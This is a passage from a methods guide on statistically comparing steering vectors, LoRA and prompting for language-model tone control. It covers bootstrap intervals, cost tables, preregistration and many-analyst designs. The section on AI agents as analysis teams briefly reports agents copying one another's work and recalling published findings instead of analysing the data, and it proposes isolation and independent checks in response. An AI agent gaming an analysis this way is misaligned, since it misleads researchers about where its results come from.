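Here m is the number of answers per concept and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same concept. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the true standard error is about 2.2 (√4.8) times the one calculated by treating all answers as independent.

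*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found effects of this size in ordinary evaluations. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test, the increase was only 10 per cent. The correction does not always change the conclusion. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models by the quality of their research proposals, resampling whole groups of related comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11 to 27 per cent and left the ranking unchanged. But *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, after a correction for subject area, a test of 12,032 questions could not separate five or six of the nine neighbouring pairs among the ten leading models.

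A paired bootstrap handles the grouping without a formula. "Paired" means that the methods face the same concepts and instructions, so the analysis uses the differences between them. The steps are:

1. For each concept, average each method's scores and subtract prompting's average from steering's.
2. Draw as many concepts as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
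3. Average the differences for the drawn concepts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the averages. The values at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form a 95 per cent interval.

Here is an example with five concepts:

| Concept | Steering | Prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 74 | 62 | 12 |
| Humour | 71 | 65 | 6 |
| Caution | 68 | 65 | 3 |
| Optimism | 70 | 72 | −2 |
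| Formality | 61 | 70 | −9 |

The average difference is 2. One draw might contain warmth twice, caution, optimism and formality, which gives (12 + 12 + 3 − 2 − 9) / 5 = 3.2. Another might contain humour, caution, optimism and formality twice, which gives −2.2. The interval over all 3,125 possible draws runs from −4.6 to 8.0. Because it includes zero, these data cannot show which method is better.

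For a lead at matched quality, the researcher changes step 1 by keeping all the answers for each drawn concept, redrawing both curves in every repetition and reading off the lead again. If every concept uses the same 20 instructions, answers to the same instruction are also related. Using different instructions for each concept avoids this.

Five concepts are too few for a trustworthy interval. *Commutator Memory* (2026), a steering paper, gives a similar warning about its own results, which came from three random seeds with ten trials each. All six intervals in the original set excluded zero when the analysis treated the 30 trials as independent, but only three of the six did when it resampled the seeds. The paper considers three seeds too few for formal intervals.

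Free software can do most of this. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that takes a table of individual scores and computes bootstrap intervals for grouped data, paired tests and corrections for multiple comparisons. One of the tests randomly flips the signs of the differences, which is equivalent to swapping the two methods' labels. With five concepts there are only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

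The interval accounts for the company's random draw of concepts but not for the choice of judge or prompt writer, which the company has to vary separately.

### What a modest design costs

The company's design needs about 30,000 answers:

| Purpose | Calculation | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 40 concepts × 3 methods × 12 settings × 10 instructions | 14,400 |
| Test curves | 40 concepts × 3 methods × 5 levels × 20 instructions | 12,000 |
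| Repeat of one level, to measure noise between runs | 40 concepts × 3 methods × 20 instructions | 2,400 |
| Unmodified model | 40 concepts × 20 instructions | 800 |
| Total | | 29,600 |

If two judges each rate every answer for concept, relevance and fluency, they make 177,600 judgements. At a minute per answer, the human sample takes eight hours to rate.

Robertson and colleagues needed about four minutes to generate 100 answers from a 27-billion-parameter model on one high-end GPU, and half a minute to judge them with a smaller model. At those rates, the company would need about 20 hours for generation and 5 for judging, plus the time to train the LoRAs. Robertson and colleagues also stored every result, so they could reuse it when a search returned to an earlier setting.

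Since generating an answer takes about eight times as long as judging it, some choices are much cheaper to vary than others:

| Change | New answers | New judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Another metric, quality level or statistical test | 0 | 0 |
| A third judge | 0 | 88,800 |
| One more steering strength on the test curve | 800 | 4,800 |
| Prompts from a second writer, tuned equally | 9,600 | 57,600 |
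| A new draw of 40 concepts | 29,600 | 177,600 |

Two judges, three definitions of quality and three quality levels already give a multiverse of 18 specifications from one set of stored answers. When choices are expensive to test, the company can first run a random sample of the combinations. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) describes this approach, which gives early estimates of how much each choice matters and lets analysts stop and fix a faulty design before running the rest.

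Whether 40 concepts are enough depends on how much the methods' lead varies. Suppose the true lead has a standard deviation of 15 points across concepts, and the difference between two answers to the same instruction has a standard deviation of 30 within a concept. The variance of the average lead is then

15²/40 + 30²/(40 × 20) = 6.75

The standard error is 2.6 points, so the study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a lead of about 7.3 points. Doubling the number of test instructions would reduce the standard error only to 2.5. Using 80 concepts with 10 instructions each would reduce it to 2.0. This would need no more test answers than the original design, but it would double the tuning. To detect the 5-point lead that the company cares about, the study would need about 85 concepts, or roughly 63,000 answers.

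### Register the plan and release the answers

The company preregisters the comparison by entering its plan on a site that records the date, such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) found only four papers on language processing that mentioned preregistration, and it offers preregistration questions for several kinds of study in the field. For a steering comparison, the plan should include the rule for drawing concepts, the tuning budget, the quality levels, the judges, the treatment of answers that never end, and the full list of specifications. The company can test its code on other concepts beforehand. If it has to change the plan later, it should report what changed and why.

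A multiverse analysis should also be planned in advance. Rewolinski and colleagues point to a preregistration protocol designed for multiverses, and to Boba and Milliways, two interactive tools for examining the results. *RegCheck* (2026) is a tool for comparing a registration with the finished paper. Linde and colleagues prefer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the study begins and can reject unreasonable options. Registered reports take longer, which is a drawback in a field where new models appear every few weeks.

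Releasing the answers takes little storage, since 29,600 answers of about 1,000 characters each fill roughly 30 megabytes. The file should have one row per answer, with the concept, instruction, method, settings, full text and every judge's ratings. Answers containing dangerous material may need restricted access. Chandrahas lacked such a file when reanalysing a published ranking of nine models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction. A more sensitive paired test might have found some of them significant, but Chandrahas could not run it because only total scores were public.

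The evidence that these practices improve conclusions is uneven. Matched tuning and grouped standard errors changed results in the cases above. Preregistration did not stop the teams in the immigration study from disagreeing, but it does make selective reporting easier to detect. The best argument for a full multiverse over a few robustness checks comes from Gao and Xiao, whose AI agents reanalysed ten published management studies. In five, the agents found that the study's own data did not support a published claim that a result was robust. The agents could be wrong about some of these cases, but they cost a median of only $56 per paper.

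### A many-analyst study of steering

A single team cannot measure how much its own habits affect the result, but a many-analyst study could if the organisers separate analysing answers from building methods.

In one part of the comparison, every team receives the same stored answers and decides how to score and compare them, which isolates the effect of judges, metrics and statistics. In the other, every team receives the same model, concept descriptions, training examples and computing budget, and builds both a prompt and a steering vector for each concept. The organisers keep the test instructions secret, generate all the answers themselves and score them all the same way. They also run some entries several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

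If every team builds both methods, the organisers can compare each team's vectors with every team's prompts. With 20 teams, this gives 400 comparisons from 40 sets of answers. If steering wins only against a few teams' prompts, those prompts were probably weak. If some teams' vectors beat nearly everyone's prompts and others beat none, the result depends on skill at building vectors.

With 40 concepts and the tuning and test budgets above, 20 teams would need about 352,000 answers. At Robertson and colleagues' rates, generating these answers and having one model judge them would take about 264 GPU-hours, or 7 per cent of the roughly 4,000 they estimate for their own project.

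Some or all of the teams could be AI agents, with several precautions:

- **Isolation.** In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents found and copied one another's work until the researchers put them in separate containers.
- **New concepts.** In early runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. Agents may likewise remember that prompting won on AxBench.
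- **Neutral instructions.** In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. The organisers should publish the exact instructions, as Bertran and colleagues recommend.
- **Several models and repeated runs.** *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed even between runs with identical settings, and advises using models from at least two providers.
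- **Independent checks.** In Gao and Xiao's ten assessments, reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to invalidate results. One agent had mistaken an invalid shuffling procedure for a randomisation test.

The organisers should also read a sample of the agents' full records instead of relying on a fixed checklist of choices. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 decisions that Bertran and colleagues recovered did not fit their list of categories, and one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. Including a few human teams would also help, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices.

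### A one-page report

The company could report its comparison in a single table. All the entries here, including the results, are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to replace prompts with steering vectors or LoRA for tone |
| Model and conditions | One 27-billion-parameter model; single English requests; up to 256 tokens; no hostile users |
| Concepts | 40, drawn at random from 300 client requests |
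| Smallest useful lead | 5 points out of 100, at a quality of 85 |
| Tuning | 12 settings per method and concept, on 10 separate instructions |
| Steering minus prompting, with 95% interval | Quality 80: +6 (1 to 11). Quality 85: +1 (−4 to 6). Quality 90: −6 (−11 to −1) |
| LoRA minus prompting, with 95% interval | Quality 80: −2 (−7 to 3). Quality 85: −4 (−9 to 1). Quality 90: −7 (−12 to −2) |
| Uncertainty | 40 concepts resampled 10,000 times |
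| Judges | Lead of steering at quality 85: +1 with judge A, −2 with judge B |
| Human check | 240 answers; judge A favours steering over prompting by 2 points (standard error 3.2) |
| Multiverse, steering and prompting | Of 18 specifications, steering leads by 5 or more in 5 and trails by 5 or more in 6; quality level matters most |
| Failures | 14 steered answers never ended and scored 0 |
| Time | GPU-hours and working hours for each method |
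| Registration and data | Links to the plan, all changes to it, and all answers |

Based on these results, the company should keep its prompts, because steering has no useful lead at the quality the company requires. Another company that accepts a quality of 80 might reasonably switch to steering.

### Three ways to write the conclusion

The SteerEval results of Xu and colleagues can illustrate the wording. One possible conclusion is too broad:

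"Prompting controls language models better than steering does."

The evidence covers only three models and three single-layer steering methods, with no hostile users or long conversations.

Another is too hedged:

"Which method works better depends on the model, the concept, the prompt and the metric, so no conclusion is possible."

The first half is true, but the second does not follow. Steering did worse than prompting in every comparison on exact strings, regardless of the model, prompt or metric, and a developer who needs a particular phrase should know that.

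A better conclusion states its scope:

"On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, we compared the best of three single-layer steering methods with the better of two prompts. Steering expressed general traits more strongly in 6 of 9 combinations of model and domain, but had a higher composite score in only 2. It never did better on exact strings. One judge scored all the answers, and each score covers eight concepts, so small differences may be due to chance."

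This version is longer, but someone with a stronger steering method or a different judge can tell which part of the claim to test.
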